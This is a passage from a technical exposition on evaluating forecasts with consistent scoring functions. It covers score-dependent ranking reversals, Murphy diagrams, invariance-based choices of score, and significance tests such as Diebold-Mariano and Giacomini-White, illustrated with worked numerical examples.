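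For means, a formula shows what the agreement depends on. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, call a forecast auto-calibrated if the mean outcome, given that the forecast is $x$, is $x$. The term $\phi'(X)(Y-X)$ in the Bregman function then averages to zero, and the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}\,S(X,Y)=\mathbb{E}\,\phi(Y)-\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X).$$

Only $\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X)$ depends on the forecaster, and a larger value is better. For squared error, the formula gives the variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the forecasts, which is 18.75 − 4 = 14.75 for the planner. The planner's forecasts of 4.5 and 0.5 average to the clerk's 2.5. For every convex $\phi$, the average of $\phi(4.5)$ and $\phi(0.5)$ is at least $\phi(2.5)$, so the clerk cannot rank ahead of the planner under any consistent score.

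The failure-time simulation of Taggart and colleagues shows the same pattern for whole distributions. Each of three forecasters knew everything the previous one knew and more, and each gave the correct distribution for what they knew. Their average continuous ranked probability scores (CRPS), a strictly proper score, were 1.374, 0.949 and 0.495, from least to best informed. The logarithmic score gave the same order. Penny, who had the same information as Hannah, the best-informed of the three, but gave the wrong distribution, had a CRPS of 0.576. The theory guarantees that Penny scores worse than Hannah, but not that she scores better than the less-informed forecaster at 0.949.

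### Three reversals

Patton then breaks one condition at a time and finds two forecasters whose order depends on the score. He mostly uses a family of Bregman functions with

$$\phi(x)=\frac{2}{a^2}\,e^{ax}, \qquad \phi''(x)=2e^{ax}.$$

As $a$ approaches zero, the weight $\phi''$ becomes constant and the score becomes squared error. A positive $a$ gives more weight to errors at high values, and so penalises overestimates more than underestimates of the same size. A negative $a$ does the opposite. Every member of the family is strictly consistent for the mean.

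| Condition that fails | Ahead under squared error | Ahead after the switch | Where the order switches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct models | Random walk | Two-period average | $a$ beyond about ±0.4 |
| No estimation error | AR(5) | AR(2) | $a$ beyond about ±0.4 |
| Nested information | "Crisis" forecaster | "Local variation" forecaster | $a$ above about 0.12 |

In the examples for models and estimation, each outcome is 1 plus a weighted sum of the previous five outcomes, with weights 0.8, 0.3, −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, plus standard normal noise. The long-run mean is 10. An autoregression, or AR($p$) model, forecasts the next outcome as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last $p$ outcomes. If the forecasters know the best coefficients for the outcomes they use, AR(5) beats AR(2) and AR(2) beats AR(1) for every value of $a$, as the theorem implies.

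**Misspecified models.** The random walk forecast repeats the last outcome, and the other forecast averages the last two. Neither has parameters to estimate, and the average uses all the information the random walk uses, but neither gives the true conditional mean. The process's coefficients imply expected squared errors of about 1.31 for the random walk and 1.34 for the average. The ranking switches when $a$ reaches about 0.4 or −0.4, where the score gives much more weight to one end of the range. After an unusually high or low outcome, the process tends to return towards 10, so both forecasts are too extreme, but the average is less so.

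**Estimation error.** Here the forecasters fit AR(2) and AR(5) by least squares to the latest 36 observations, or three years of monthly data. AR(5) is the correct model, but it has three more coefficients to estimate than AR(2), which omits three useful lags. In 10,000 simulated periods, AR(5) had the lower average loss when $a$ was near zero, and AR(2) did when $|a|$ exceeded about 0.4. Fitting to more observations would reduce the estimation error and eventually restore the ranking with known coefficients.

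Two forecasters' information is not nested when each knows something the other doesn't. In this design, the outcome is the sum of three independent parts: the first is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the second is −5 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0, and the third is standard normal noise. The "local variation" forecaster sees only the first part and forecasts 0.75 or −1.25. The "crisis" forecaster sees only the second part and forecasts −5 or 0. Both report the true mean given what they know.

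Both forecasts are auto-calibrated, so the formula above applies. It gives an expected squared error of 2.00 for the crisis forecasts, which have a variance of 1.19, and 2.19 for the local forecasts, which have a variance of 1. The crisis forecasts reach lower and the local forecasts reach higher, so the ranking depends on which end of the range the scoring function weights more. Patton says the ranking switches at zero, but the formula puts the switch at about 0.12, so squared error still ranks the crisis forecaster first.

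He also simulated designs closer to economic data, with 10,000 observations each. In one resembling inflation or long-term bond yields, a random walk beat a correctly specified AR(5) fitted to 100 observations under squared error, but lost once $a$ exceeded about 0.5 in absolute value. In another, resembling daily stock returns, one forecaster tracked changes in the mean and the other tracked changes in volatility. For the 5% quantile, the volatility forecaster won under every score he tried. For the 25% quantile, the ranking switched close to the pinball loss, the most common quantile score, so the two forecasters scored nearly the same under it.

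### A wrong model fitted in three ways

Misspecification can also make a model's fitted parameters depend on the choice of score. If the model is correct, minimising the expected value of any strictly consistent score gives the same parameters. Patton gives a misspecified example in which the outcome equals $Z^2$ plus noise, where the predictor $Z$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, but the forecaster assumes a straight line.

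| Score used for fitting | Best line |
| --- | --- |
| $a=-0.5$ | $0.75+Z$ |
| Squared error | $2Z$ |
| $a=0.25$ | $-3+4Z$ |

A straight line can't follow the curve everywhere, so the weights determine where it fits well. The line for $a=-0.5$ is flatter and fits better at low values of $Z$, while the line for $a=0.25$ is steeper and fits better at high values. Three forecasters who used these lines would have the same data, model and target, but each would rank first under the score used to fit their own line. Patton therefore wants evaluators to announce one specific score as well as the functional.

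### Professional and consumer forecasts of inflation

Patton looked for such reversals in forecasts of US consumer price inflation one year ahead, over the 136 quarters from mid-1982 to mid-2016. He compared the median forecast in the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) with the median in the University of Michigan's survey of consumers, and with the Federal Reserve staff's "Greenbook" forecasts, available up to 2013. He also compared individual SPF participants. All three conditions for agreement probably fail here, because inflation is hard to model, the records are short, and consumers, professionals and Federal Reserve staff use different information.

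Besides the exponential family, he used Bregman functions with $\phi(x)=|x|^k$. Squared error is the case $k=2$, and a larger $k$ gives more weight to values far from zero.

| Comparison | Lower loss below the switch | Lower loss above it | Switch in $k$ | Switch in $a$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPF and Michigan | SPF | Michigan | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| SPF and Greenbook | SPF | Greenbook | 1.5 | −0.2 |
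| Participants 20 and 506 | 20 | 506 | 2.25 | about 0 |
| Participants 506 and 510 | 510 | 510 | none | none |

Under squared error, the Greenbook came first, the SPF second and the consumers a close third. The two surveys had almost the same average forecast, 3.16%, while inflation averaged 2.76%. But the SPF median peaked at 8.1%, the Michigan median at 6.9% and inflation at 6.3%. Scores with a large $k$ or $a$ penalise very high forecasts severely, which probably explains why the consumers win under them.

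Participant 20 once forecast 12.1%, whereas participant 506 never forecast above 2.6% and was usually too low. Which of them ranks higher depends on whether the scoring function penalises forecasts more for being too high or too low.

In the data, the ranking by average score changes with the scoring function, but this doesn't establish that the ranking by expected score does too. Patton tested the differences in average loss at individual parameter values and found none significant. The simulations are better evidence that real reversals occur, because their data-generating process is known and their samples are large.

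### When one forecast is always nearer on the same side

The three conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* derives another sufficient condition from order sensitivity. If the same forecaster's forecast lies between the true value and the other forecast in every period, an order-sensitive score gives the nearer forecast an expected score no higher than the other's in every period, and therefore on average. All regular consistent scores for quantiles and expectiles are order sensitive, so the nearer forecast dominates, meaning its expected score is no higher under any of them.

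A cautious planner, for example, has the overhaul calendar but reacts to it too little, forecasting 3.5 in overhaul months and 1.5 in the others. Her model is wrong every month, but her forecast always lies between the true mean (4.5 in overhaul months and 0.5 in the others) and the clerk's forecast of 2.5. She therefore beats the clerk under every strictly consistent score for the mean.

A forecaster with less information can dominate one who has more but misuses it. In an example from *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, a number $m$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution in each period, and the outcome is normal with mean $m$ and variance 1. One forecaster knows nothing about $m$ and always forecasts 0. Another knows $m$ but gets the sign wrong and forecasts $-m$. Zero always lies between $m$ and $-m$, so the first forecaster dominates the second. Their expected squared errors are 2 and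 5, compared with 1 for someone who forecasts $m$. Since the distribution is symmetric, the same argument works for the median.

The same example includes an "unfocused" forecaster, who knows $m$ but whose forecast of the mean is $m+1$ or $m-1$ with equal probability. Neither this forecast nor the constant forecast 0 always lies between the other and $m$, and both have an expected squared error of 2. The unfocused forecaster scores better if the weight $\phi''$ is concentrated near zero, but the constant forecast scores better under Patton's exponential family with any $a$ other than zero.

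The true value in this argument must be conditional on all the information behind both forecasts, which in the crisis example includes the local signal and the crisis signal. When there is no crisis and the local signal is 1, the true mean is 1, and the local forecast of 0.75 lies between it and the crisis forecast of 0. When there is a crisis and the local signal is −1, the true mean is −6, and the crisis forecast of −5 lies between it and the local forecast of −1.25. Each forecast is nearer in one of these cases, so the argument doesn't apply. Evaluators with real data can seldom check the condition, because they see the outcomes but not the true conditional means.

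### How often do the scores agree?

Krüger and Ziegel give conditions for dominance that involve only the joint distribution of each forecast and the outcome. If forecasts $X$ and $X'$ are both auto-calibrated, $X$ dominates $X'$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}\,\phi(X) \ge \mathbb{E}\,\phi(X')$ for every convex $\phi$, which means roughly that $X$ is more spread out. Suppose the outcome is the sum of four independent shocks with the same distribution and mean zero. A forecaster who sees the first two shocks dominates a forecaster who sees only the third, although neither has all of the other's information.

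Consistent scoring functions can also agree on a ranking when models have errors. If two forecasts equal the same conditional mean plus unsystematic errors symmetric around zero, the forecast whose errors tend to be smaller in size dominates. The AR(2) and AR(5) example does not meet this condition, because the errors from omitting lags depend on recent outcomes and are therefore systematic.

Krüger and Ziegel compared SPF forecasts of GDP deflator inflation from 1984 to 2018 with two simple benchmarks. One repeats the latest value and the other averages the latest four. If forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal, the estimates imply that the SPF dominates in six of the ten comparisons across forecast horizons. The conditions they checked were inconclusive in the other four.

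Patton calls sensitivity to the choice of score "the norm, not the exception". Delong and Wüthrich (2026) support him in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*. One auto-calibrated forecast of a non-negative quantity can dominate another only if their Lorenz curves, which show what share of the total the smallest forecasts account for, do not cross. Delong and Wüthrich write that curves that never cross are very rare in practice.

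A crossing shows only that some consistent score reverses the ranking, and that score may be one nobody wants to use. The SPF ranks below the consumers only when $k$ exceeds 3.5, which is far from squared error. The reversal between the SPF and the Greenbook is harder to dismiss because it happens at $k=1.5$, closer to squared error.

### Shares that add up to one

For some functionals, consistency leaves no choice of score, so this kind of disagreement cannot arise. In November 2026, Navas found such a functional for forecasts of shares that add up to one, such as market shares. For the ordinary mean of such shares, consistent scores can still rank forecasters differently. In his example, the true mean is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), and each of two forecasters always repeats a single forecast. The table gives each forecaster's excess under squared error, summed over the three shares, and under the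 Kullback–Leibler loss, where the excess of a forecast $q$ of the mean $\mu$ is $\sum_i \mu_i\log(\mu_i/q_i)$.

| Forecast | Squared error | Kullback–Leibler loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 0.0150 | 0.0367 |
| (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) | 0.0096 | 0.0843 |

Both losses are strictly consistent for the mean. Squared error ranks (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) first because it is closer to the true mean in every share. The Kullback–Leibler loss ranks it second because it weights errors in small shares more heavily, and this forecast gives only 2% to a category whose mean share is 10%. The two forecasts lie on a straight line through the true mean, on opposite sides of it, so order sensitivity does not determine which one ranks higher.

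Navas contrasts this with the Fréchet mean, the composition with the smallest expected squared distance to the outcome, where the distance between compositions $p$ and $q$ is

$$d(p,q)=2\arccos\sum_i\sqrt{p_i q_i}.$$

Doubling the square root of each share turns a composition into a point on a sphere of radius 2, and $d$ is the distance along its surface. By Osband's principle, every sufficiently smooth consistent score comes from reweighting the identification function. With three or more categories, the curvature of the sphere prevents any reweighting except multiplication by a constant. Each of these scores is therefore a positive multiple of $d^2$ plus a term that depends only on the outcome, so they all rank any two forecasters in the same order, even if the forecasters' models are wrong and their information is not nested.

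With only two categories the sphere reduces to an arc, which can be straightened into a line, and the many Bregman functions return.

The scores agree because the functional has changed from the ordinary mean to the Fréchet mean. Suppose the outcome is (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) with equal probability. Its ordinary mean is (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), but its Fréchet mean is about (0.44, 0.44, 0.12). As forecasts of the Fréchet mean, (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) beats (0.49, 0.49, 0.02) under every smooth consistent score. A company that budgets from expected market shares still needs the ordinary mean, and the two losses in the table rank forecasts of that mean differently.

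## How should one choose among the consistent scoring functions?

When forecasts are imperfect, two scoring functions that are both consistent for the mean can rank different forecasters first. An evaluator who asks for the mean must therefore also choose a scoring function and decide how much of that choice to announce.

### What to announce

Gneiting says evaluators can announce either the scoring function or an elicitable functional. If they announce a functional, they can score the forecasts with any function that is consistent for it. This second option also works for an evaluator who doesn't know what users will do with the forecasts.

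Patton accepts only the first option. The best straight line through a curved relationship depends on the score, so someone told only to "forecast the mean" doesn't know which line to fit. Patton adds that the problem is worse when everyone knows the outcome has a symmetric distribution, because the evaluator could then use scores for the mean, the median or a combination of the two. Even when the score is announced, a steadier estimation method may do better than minimising that score if there is little data.

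*Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, which Gneiting co-wrote, accepts this argument wherever forecasters receive a reward. The competition platform Kaggle, for example, routinely tells participants which scoring function it will use before a contest starts. But sometimes nobody can specify just one. A national weather service has many kinds of users, a company may keep its costs confidential, and a researcher developing a general method has no particular user in mind.

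The two recommendations therefore suit different evaluators. A contest organiser needs a single ranking and can name one score, but a weather service that named one score would have to favour some of its users over others. In either case, Fissler and Ziegel want evaluators to fix the score before seeing the data, because otherwise they could pick whichever score gives the ranking they want.

### One elementary score for each threshold

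For evaluators who can't name a single score, *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* reduces the choice to a family with one parameter. For the mean, the elementary score with threshold $\theta$ is

$$S_\theta(x,y)=\begin{cases}|y-\theta| & \text{if } \min(x,y)\le\theta<\max(x,y),\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the forecast is 5 and the outcome is 10. A threshold of 7 lies between them, so the elementary score is 10 − 7 = 3. With a threshold of 4 or 12, the forecast and outcome are on the same side, so the score is 0.

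Apart from technical exceptions, every consistent score for the mean is a weighted average of elementary scores, with non-negative weights that need not add up to one. For a smooth Bregman function, the weight at $\theta$ is $\phi''(\theta)$:

$$S(x,y)=\int \phi''(\theta)\,S_\theta(x,y)\,d\theta.$$

This is the integral that produced the Bregman functions from Osband's principle, written in a new way. Squared error has a weight of 2 at every threshold, and QLIKE has a weight of $1/\theta^2$. For the forecast of 5 and the outcome of 10, they give

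$$2\int_5^{10}(10-\theta)\,d\theta = 25 \quad\text{and}\quad \int_5^{10}\frac{10-\theta}{\theta^2}\,d\theta = 1-\ln 2\approx 0.31.$$

Quantiles and expectiles work the same way. For the $\alpha$-quantile, the elementary score is $\alpha$ if the threshold $\theta$ lies above the forecast and below the outcome $y$, and $1-\alpha$ if it lies below the forecast and above the outcome. The weight is the derivative of the rescaling $g$. If the forecast of the 0.9-quantile is 5 and the outcome is 10, the elementary score is 0.9 at every threshold between them, and a constant weight of 1 gives the pinball loss of 4.5. For the $\tau$-expectile, the elementary score is $\tau|y-\theta|$ in the first case and $(1-\tau)|y-\theta|$ in the second.

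An elementary score is consistent but not strictly consistent. With a threshold of 7, for instance, forecasts of 2.5 and 5 always get the same score. A weighted average of elementary scores is strictly consistent if every interval of thresholds has some weight and the expectations are finite.

### Regret in an investment decision

The elementary score measures the loss from using a forecast to make a yes-or-no decision. Suppose an investor can buy the revenue from next month's spare-part sales at a fixed price, equal to the revenue from 7 parts. The investor buys if the forecast mean is above 7 parts.

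If the forecast is 5, the investor does not buy. If ten parts then sell, buying would have earned a profit of 3. The investor's regret, the shortfall compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, is therefore 3, which equals the elementary score. If the forecast is 10 and only five parts sell, the investor buys and loses 2, which again equals the elementary score.

Taxes can make an investor's decision depend on an expectile other than the mean. If the state taxes profits at 50% and allows no deduction for losses, a loss costs the investor twice as much as an equal profit earns after tax. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* shows that the investor should then buy only if the 1/3-expectile is above the price.

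For a quantile, the decision is a bet with fixed stakes. A gambler pays 1 to enter and receives 10 if sales exceed the threshold. Entering is worth it if the probability of winning is above 0.1, that is, if the 0.9-quantile of sales is above the threshold. Wrongly staying out costs 9 and wrongly entering costs 1, however far sales are from the threshold.

### Dominance and the Murphy diagram

One forecast dominates another if it does at least as well under every consistent score. Checking the elementary scores is enough to establish this. If one forecast's expected elementary score is no higher than the other's at every threshold, the same is true of any weighted average of these scores, and so of every consistent score. Conversely, each elementary score is itself consistent, so a forecast that does worse at even one threshold does not dominate.

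A Murphy diagram plots the average elementary score against the threshold, with one curve for each forecaster. It takes its name from the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who drew similar diagrams for probability forecasts in 1977. One forecaster dominates another if the first forecaster's curve never lies above the second's.

The table gives five points on the curves of the clerk, who always forecasts 2.5 parts, and the planner, who forecasts 4.5 in overhaul months and 0.5 in the others.

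| Threshold | Clerk | Planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 1.88 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 7 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

At prices below 0.5 or above 4.5, the two forecasts always lead to the same decision, so the curves coincide. Between those prices, the planner's curve is lower, so the planner dominates. The area between the curves is 2. Squared error has a weight of 2 at every threshold, so the planner's advantage under squared error is twice that area, or 4, which matches the difference between 18.75 and 14.75.

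With a finite record of mean forecasts, an evaluator can establish dominance in that record by comparing two forecasters' average score curves only at each forecast and just to its left. Their scores differ in a given month only if one would buy at the threshold $\theta$ and the other would not. The difference is then $y-\theta$ or its negative, which is a straight line in $\theta$. The gap between the average curves can therefore bend or jump only at the forecasts.

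*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* applies the diagram to two-hour-ahead forecasts of hourly average wind speed at the Stateline wind energy centre in the Pacific Northwest. It compares a regime-switching space-time method (RST) with a simpler autoregressive one (AR). The horizontal axis shows threshold wind speeds, and the height of each curve is the average elementary score over 5,136 hours in 2003. A second panel plots the RST score minus the AR score, so negative values favour RST.

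The diagram for mean forecasts favours RST, and so does another for forecasts of the 0.9-quantile. The quantile forecasts suggest that this is because RST gave a tighter upper limit with about the right coverage. Its forecasts were above the outcome 89.7% of the time and AR's were 90.9% of the time, both close to the intended 90%, but the RST forecasts averaged 9.2 metres per second, compared with 9.7 for AR.

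The diagram also works for probabilities, since the probability of an event is the mean of a variable that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The threshold is then the cost of a precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. Over 186 quarters, the SPF's probabilities of a US recession in the current quarter had a lower (better) average score at every threshold than those from a statistical model using interest rates, so the SPF had the better record whatever a user's costs were.

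### Conditions that guarantee dominance

Nested information and order sensitivity can each guarantee dominance, as can greater spread when both forecasts are auto-calibrated. Krüger and Ziegel illustrate the last condition with forecasts of the Dow Jones index's log daily volatility over 3,580 days. One model uses the VIX, a volatility index computed from option prices, and the other uses past absolute returns. Both models' forecasts appear auto-calibrated, since regressing the outcome on either gives an intercept close to 0 and a slope close to 1. The VIX forecasts are more spread out and explain 64% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 48% for the other model. The data are consistent with the VIX model dominating the other model, but not with the other model dominating it.

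Without auto-calibration, extra spread may be only noise. If each forecast is jointly normal with the outcome and has the correct overall mean, whether one dominates the other depends on each forecast's standard deviation and the slope $\beta$ from regressing the outcome on that forecast. A slope below 1 means that the forecasts are too extreme. When both slopes are between 0 and 1, a forecast dominates if its standard deviation is no larger than the other's and its covariance with the outcome is at least as high.

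The SPF's inflation forecasts for the current quarter meet this condition when compared with a forecast that repeats the latest value.

| | SPF | Latest value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation | 0.92 | 1.16 |
| Slope $\beta$ | 0.90 | 0.47 |
| Covariance with inflation | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Krüger and Ziegel also compare two ways of estimating the same correct linear model. If the estimation errors are jointly normal with mean zero, a method that estimates every combination of the coefficients at least as precisely as the other gives the dominant forecast, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose between scores.

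### When the curves cross

If the expected curves cross, neither forecast dominates, and some consistent scores favour each. The diagram shows which thresholds favour which forecaster. The "crisis" and "local variation" forecasters in Patton's example have curves that cross at about −0.83. The crisis forecaster does better at thresholds from −5 up to that point, and the local forecaster from there to 0.75. An investor whose price is always −2 should therefore use the crisis forecasts, whatever the ranking under squared error. (A negative price is a subsidy.)

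In the comparison of inflation surveys, the SPF does better at low thresholds and the Michigan survey of consumers at high ones. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* suggests this is because the consumers' forecasts were closer to the high inflation rates before 1992. However, the curves are averages over only 129 quarters, and noise in the outcomes affects them, as *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026) warns, so they can cross by chance.

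Delong and Wüthrich prove that the Murphy curves of two auto-calibrated forecasts cross as often as their Lorenz curves. If the curves cross only once, one forecast can still dominate the other under a subclass of the consistent scores. The crisis forecaster, for example, wins under squared error, which weights all thresholds equally. Moving weight from higher to lower thresholds can only help this forecaster, so they also win under every score whose weights never increase with the threshold.

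### Using the user's costs

If the evaluator knows what wrong forecasts cost the user, Fissler and Ziegel recommend using those costs as the score. This may change which functional the evaluator should ask for. For example, if each missing part costs a warehouse 9 and each surplus part costs it 1, the cost is ten times the pinball loss for the 0.9-quantile, so the evaluator should ask for that quantile instead of the mean.

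If the user makes yes-or-no decisions based on the mean, the weights should reflect how often each threshold occurs and how much is at stake. If an investor sees only prices between 2 and 4, all the weight should go on that range. The resulting score is still consistent, but it gives any two forecasts above 4 the same score, because they lead this investor to the same decisions.

Brehmer, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing the statistical evaluation of earthquake forecasts*, use this reasoning to choose between squared error and the Poisson score, $x-y\log x$. Both are strictly consistent for the mean, and the Poisson score doesn't require the counts to follow a Poisson distribution. They compared five models that forecast the number of earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more in the following week, for each of 8,993 cells covering Italy, from 2005 to 2020.

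| Model | Squared error | Poisson score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM, a single model | 0.8407 | 2.71 |
| LRWA, a weighted average of three models | 0.8421 | 2.69 |

Of the five models, LM ranked first under squared error and LRWA under the Poisson score. In the Murphy diagram, each model was best over some range of thresholds.

The threshold is the cost of a precaution, such as an evacuation, divided by its benefit per earthquake. If an evacuation costs 1 million euros and would save 100 million per earthquake, it is worthwhile when the expected number of earthquakes exceeds 0.01. Realistic thresholds are very small because damaging earthquakes are rare. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, while the Poisson score weights a threshold $\theta$ by $1/\theta$, so a threshold of 0.01 gets 100 times the weight of a threshold of 1. Brehmer and colleagues therefore consider the Poisson score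 more relevant. Their argument supports the choice of score more strongly than it supports LRWA, whose lead over LM was not statistically significant.

The weights must also be the same for every forecaster. The Gini index, which insurers often use to judge how well a model separates high risks from low ones, does not meet this requirement. Delong and Wüthrich show that its implied weights depend on the forecasts, so it effectively uses a different score for each model.

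### Rankings that don't depend on units

When the costs are unknown, the evaluator can at least require that the ranking stay the same whether sales are counted in parts or boxes. A score has this property if it is homogeneous, meaning that multiplying forecasts and outcomes by any positive number $c$ multiplies every difference between two scores by $c^b$, for some fixed degree $b$.

A change of units multiplies all thresholds by $c$, so the relative weights must survive that multiplication. Among smooth weights on positive thresholds, only powers do. For positive quantities, this leaves one family of scores for the mean and one for each quantile:

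| Degree $b$ | Mean, weight $\theta^{b-2}$ | Quantile, weight $\theta^{b-1}$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Squared error | Pinball loss applied to squares |
| 1 | Poisson score | Pinball loss |
| 0 | QLIKE | Pinball loss applied to logarithms |

Other values of $b$ are possible. Patton's exponential scores are not homogeneous, so the ranking can depend on the units unless $a$ is rescaled. A score with $a=0.5$ for inflation in percentage points gives the same ranking as one with $a=50$ for inflation as a fraction. Keeping $a=0.5$ after switching to fractions would give a score close to squared error.

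Requiring a scoring function to be homogeneous does not determine its degree, which matters when an evaluator averages over quantities of different sizes. Suppose one product sells 100 times as much as another, and the forecasts for both are 10% too high. The larger product contributes 10,000 times as much to the total under squared error, 100 times as much under the Poisson score and the same amount under QLIKE. QLIKE is the only Bregman function, up to constants, that depends solely on the ratio of outcome to forecast.

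For a reported mean $m$ and variance $v$, Fissler and Ziegel give the score $((m-y)^2-2v)/v^2$, which also ranks forecasts the same way in any unit. Its expected value never falls as the report moves in a straight line away from the true mean and variance, unlike that of the joint score that penalised moving halfway to the truth.

### Rankings that don't depend on where zero is

Some quantities have an arbitrary zero. Converting temperatures from degrees Celsius to kelvins adds 273.15 to each, and this should not change which forecaster is better. Suppose the true mean is 10 °C and the forecasts are 5 °C and 16 °C.

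| Excess expected score | Forecast 5 °C | Forecast 16 °C |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared error, either scale | 25 | 36 |
| QLIKE, in degrees Celsius | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| QLIKE, in kelvins | 0.00016 | 0.00022 |

QLIKE ranks the warmer forecast first in Celsius and second in kelvins. Squared error gives the same ranking on both scales.

Fissler and Ziegel require that differences between scores stay the same when the same number is added to all forecasts and outcomes. The weight must then be the same at all thresholds. Under their regularity conditions, this leaves only **squared error** for the mean and only the **pinball loss** for a quantile, up to constant factors and terms that depend only on the outcome. Both are homogeneous, so they also satisfy the requirement about units.

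This is a good reason to use squared error for temperatures, but a weaker one for sales, rainfall or earthquake counts, where zero means none and an error of one unit may matter more at low values than at high ones. Squared error passes both tests for the Italian earthquake forecasts too, but it gives most of its weight to thresholds at which nobody would order an evacuation. If the evaluator knows even the rough range of users' thresholds, that knowledge should take priority over invariance.

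## How much does an average score over past forecasts prove?

The planner, who has the customer's overhaul calendar, has a lower expected score than the clerk under every strictly consistent score for the mean. But an evaluator sees only a record of past months, in which luck can make one forecaster look better when neither is, or hide a real advantage.

The table describes 40 months in which every outcome occurs exactly as often as its probability implies. The score difference is the clerk's squared error minus the planner's, so a positive value means the planner's forecast was closer.

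| Type of month | Parts sold | Number of months | Score difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overhaul | 10 | 9 | 26 |
| Overhaul | 0 | 11 | −14 |
| Other | 10 | 1 | −34 |
| Other | 0 | 19 | 6 |

The average difference is 4, but the individual differences have a standard deviation of 15.4. If the months are independent, the standard error of the average is 15.4/√40, or 2.43.

In 1995, Diebold and Mariano proposed a test of whether the expected difference is zero. It divides the average difference by its standard error:

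$$t=\frac{\bar d}{\widehat{\mathrm{se}}(\bar d)}.$$

If the expected difference is zero, $t$ approximately follows a standard normal distribution in a long record, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. Here $t$ is 1.65, and the 95% confidence interval for the expected difference runs from −0.8 to 8.8, so the evaluator can't rule out that the clerk is just as good. The evaluator would need about 116 months of data, or nearly ten years, to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

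### When one surprise affects several scores

Score differences from neighbouring periods are often correlated. A one-year-ahead inflation forecast issued every quarter shares three of its four quarters with the next one, so a single oil shock affects several scores. If $\gamma_h$ is the covariance between differences $h$ periods apart, the variance of the average is approximately

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\gamma_0+2\sum_{h\ge 1}\gamma_h\Big).$$

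Suppose the warehouse's score differences had a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring months and none between months further apart. The variance of their average would be 1.6 times as large as it would be with no correlation, and $t$ would fall from 1.65 to 1.30.

Evaluators estimate these covariances, usually by including a limited number of lags. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons*, warn that the estimated variance tends to be too small, especially when dependence is strong and the record is short. Too many differences then appear significant. The block bootstrap, an alternative, builds artificial records by drawing blocks of consecutive periods, so that most neighbouring periods stay together. In one of the paper's macroeconomic comparisons, allowing for dependence roughly doubled the width of the confidence intervals.

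The Diebold-Mariano test compares the forecasts as they were issued, including the effects of any errors in fitting the models. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) contrasts this with West's (1996) question of whether two models would be equally accurate with their best parameter values. The two questions can have different answers when estimation error is large, as with Patton's AR(5) and AR(2) models.

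### Equal on average, but predictably different

Suppose one analyst correctly forecasts 4.5 parts in overhaul months but says 2.5 in ordinary months. A second analyst correctly forecasts 0.5 in ordinary months but says 2.5 in overhaul months. Each has an excess expected squared error of 4 in half the months and 0 in the rest. Their expected scores over all months are therefore equal, but anyone who knows when the overhauls are scheduled can pick the better analyst for each month in advance.

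Giacomini and White's test of 2006 looks for such patterns. Its null hypothesis is that the expected score difference is zero in every period, given what was known beforehand:

$$\mathbb{E}[d_t\mid \mathcal{F}_{t-1}]=0 \quad\text{for all } t.$$

If this is true, multiplying $d_t$ by any variable known in advance gives a product with mean zero. The evaluator chooses $q$ such variables, collected in a vector $h_{t-1}$, and averages the products $Z_t=h_{t-1}d_t$. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, give the test statistic as

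$$T=n\,\bar Z'\,\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar Z,$$

where $\hat\Omega$ estimates the variance of $\sqrt n\,\bar Z$. In a long record, $T$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $q$ degrees of freedom.

For the two analysts, a natural choice of variables is a constant and a variable that is 1 in overhaul months and −1 in the others. Over the same 40 months, the average score difference is exactly zero, so the Diebold-Mariano test finds no difference between the analysts. The conditional statistic is 4.3, below the 5% critical value of 5.99, but a record twice as long with the same proportions would give 8.5. A significant result would give the manager a reason to use the first analyst in overhaul months and the second in the rest, which reproduces the planner's forecasts. The conditional test can only find patterns related to the chosen variables, so an evaluator who left out calendar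 variables could miss this one.

### Outcomes that nobody observes exactly

Sometimes the evaluator never learns the true outcome and has to use a noisy substitute, or proxy. For example, statistical agencies revise their GDP growth figures for years. Suppose the warehouse infers its sales from stock counts, and the inferred figure is five parts too high or five too low, with equal probability. The inferred sales can be negative, but their mean is still 2.5.

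| Forecast | Absolute error, true sales | Absolute error, inferred sales | Squared error, true sales | Squared error, inferred sales |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (the median) | 2.5 | 6.25 | 25 | 50 |
| 2.5 (the mean) | 3.75 | 5.63 | 18.75 | 43.75 |

The noise reverses the ranking under absolute error because the median of inferred sales is 5. Under squared error, it raises both expected scores by 25, so the gap between them stays at 6.25.

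This works for every Bregman function. The difference between the scores of two forecasts $x_1$ and $x_2$ is

$$S(x_1,y)-S(x_2,y)=c(x_1,x_2)+\big(\phi'(x_2)-\phi'(x_1)\big)\,y,$$

where $c$ does not involve the outcome. Since the outcome enters only linearly, a proxy with the same mean, given the information available when the forecasts were made, leaves the expected difference unchanged.

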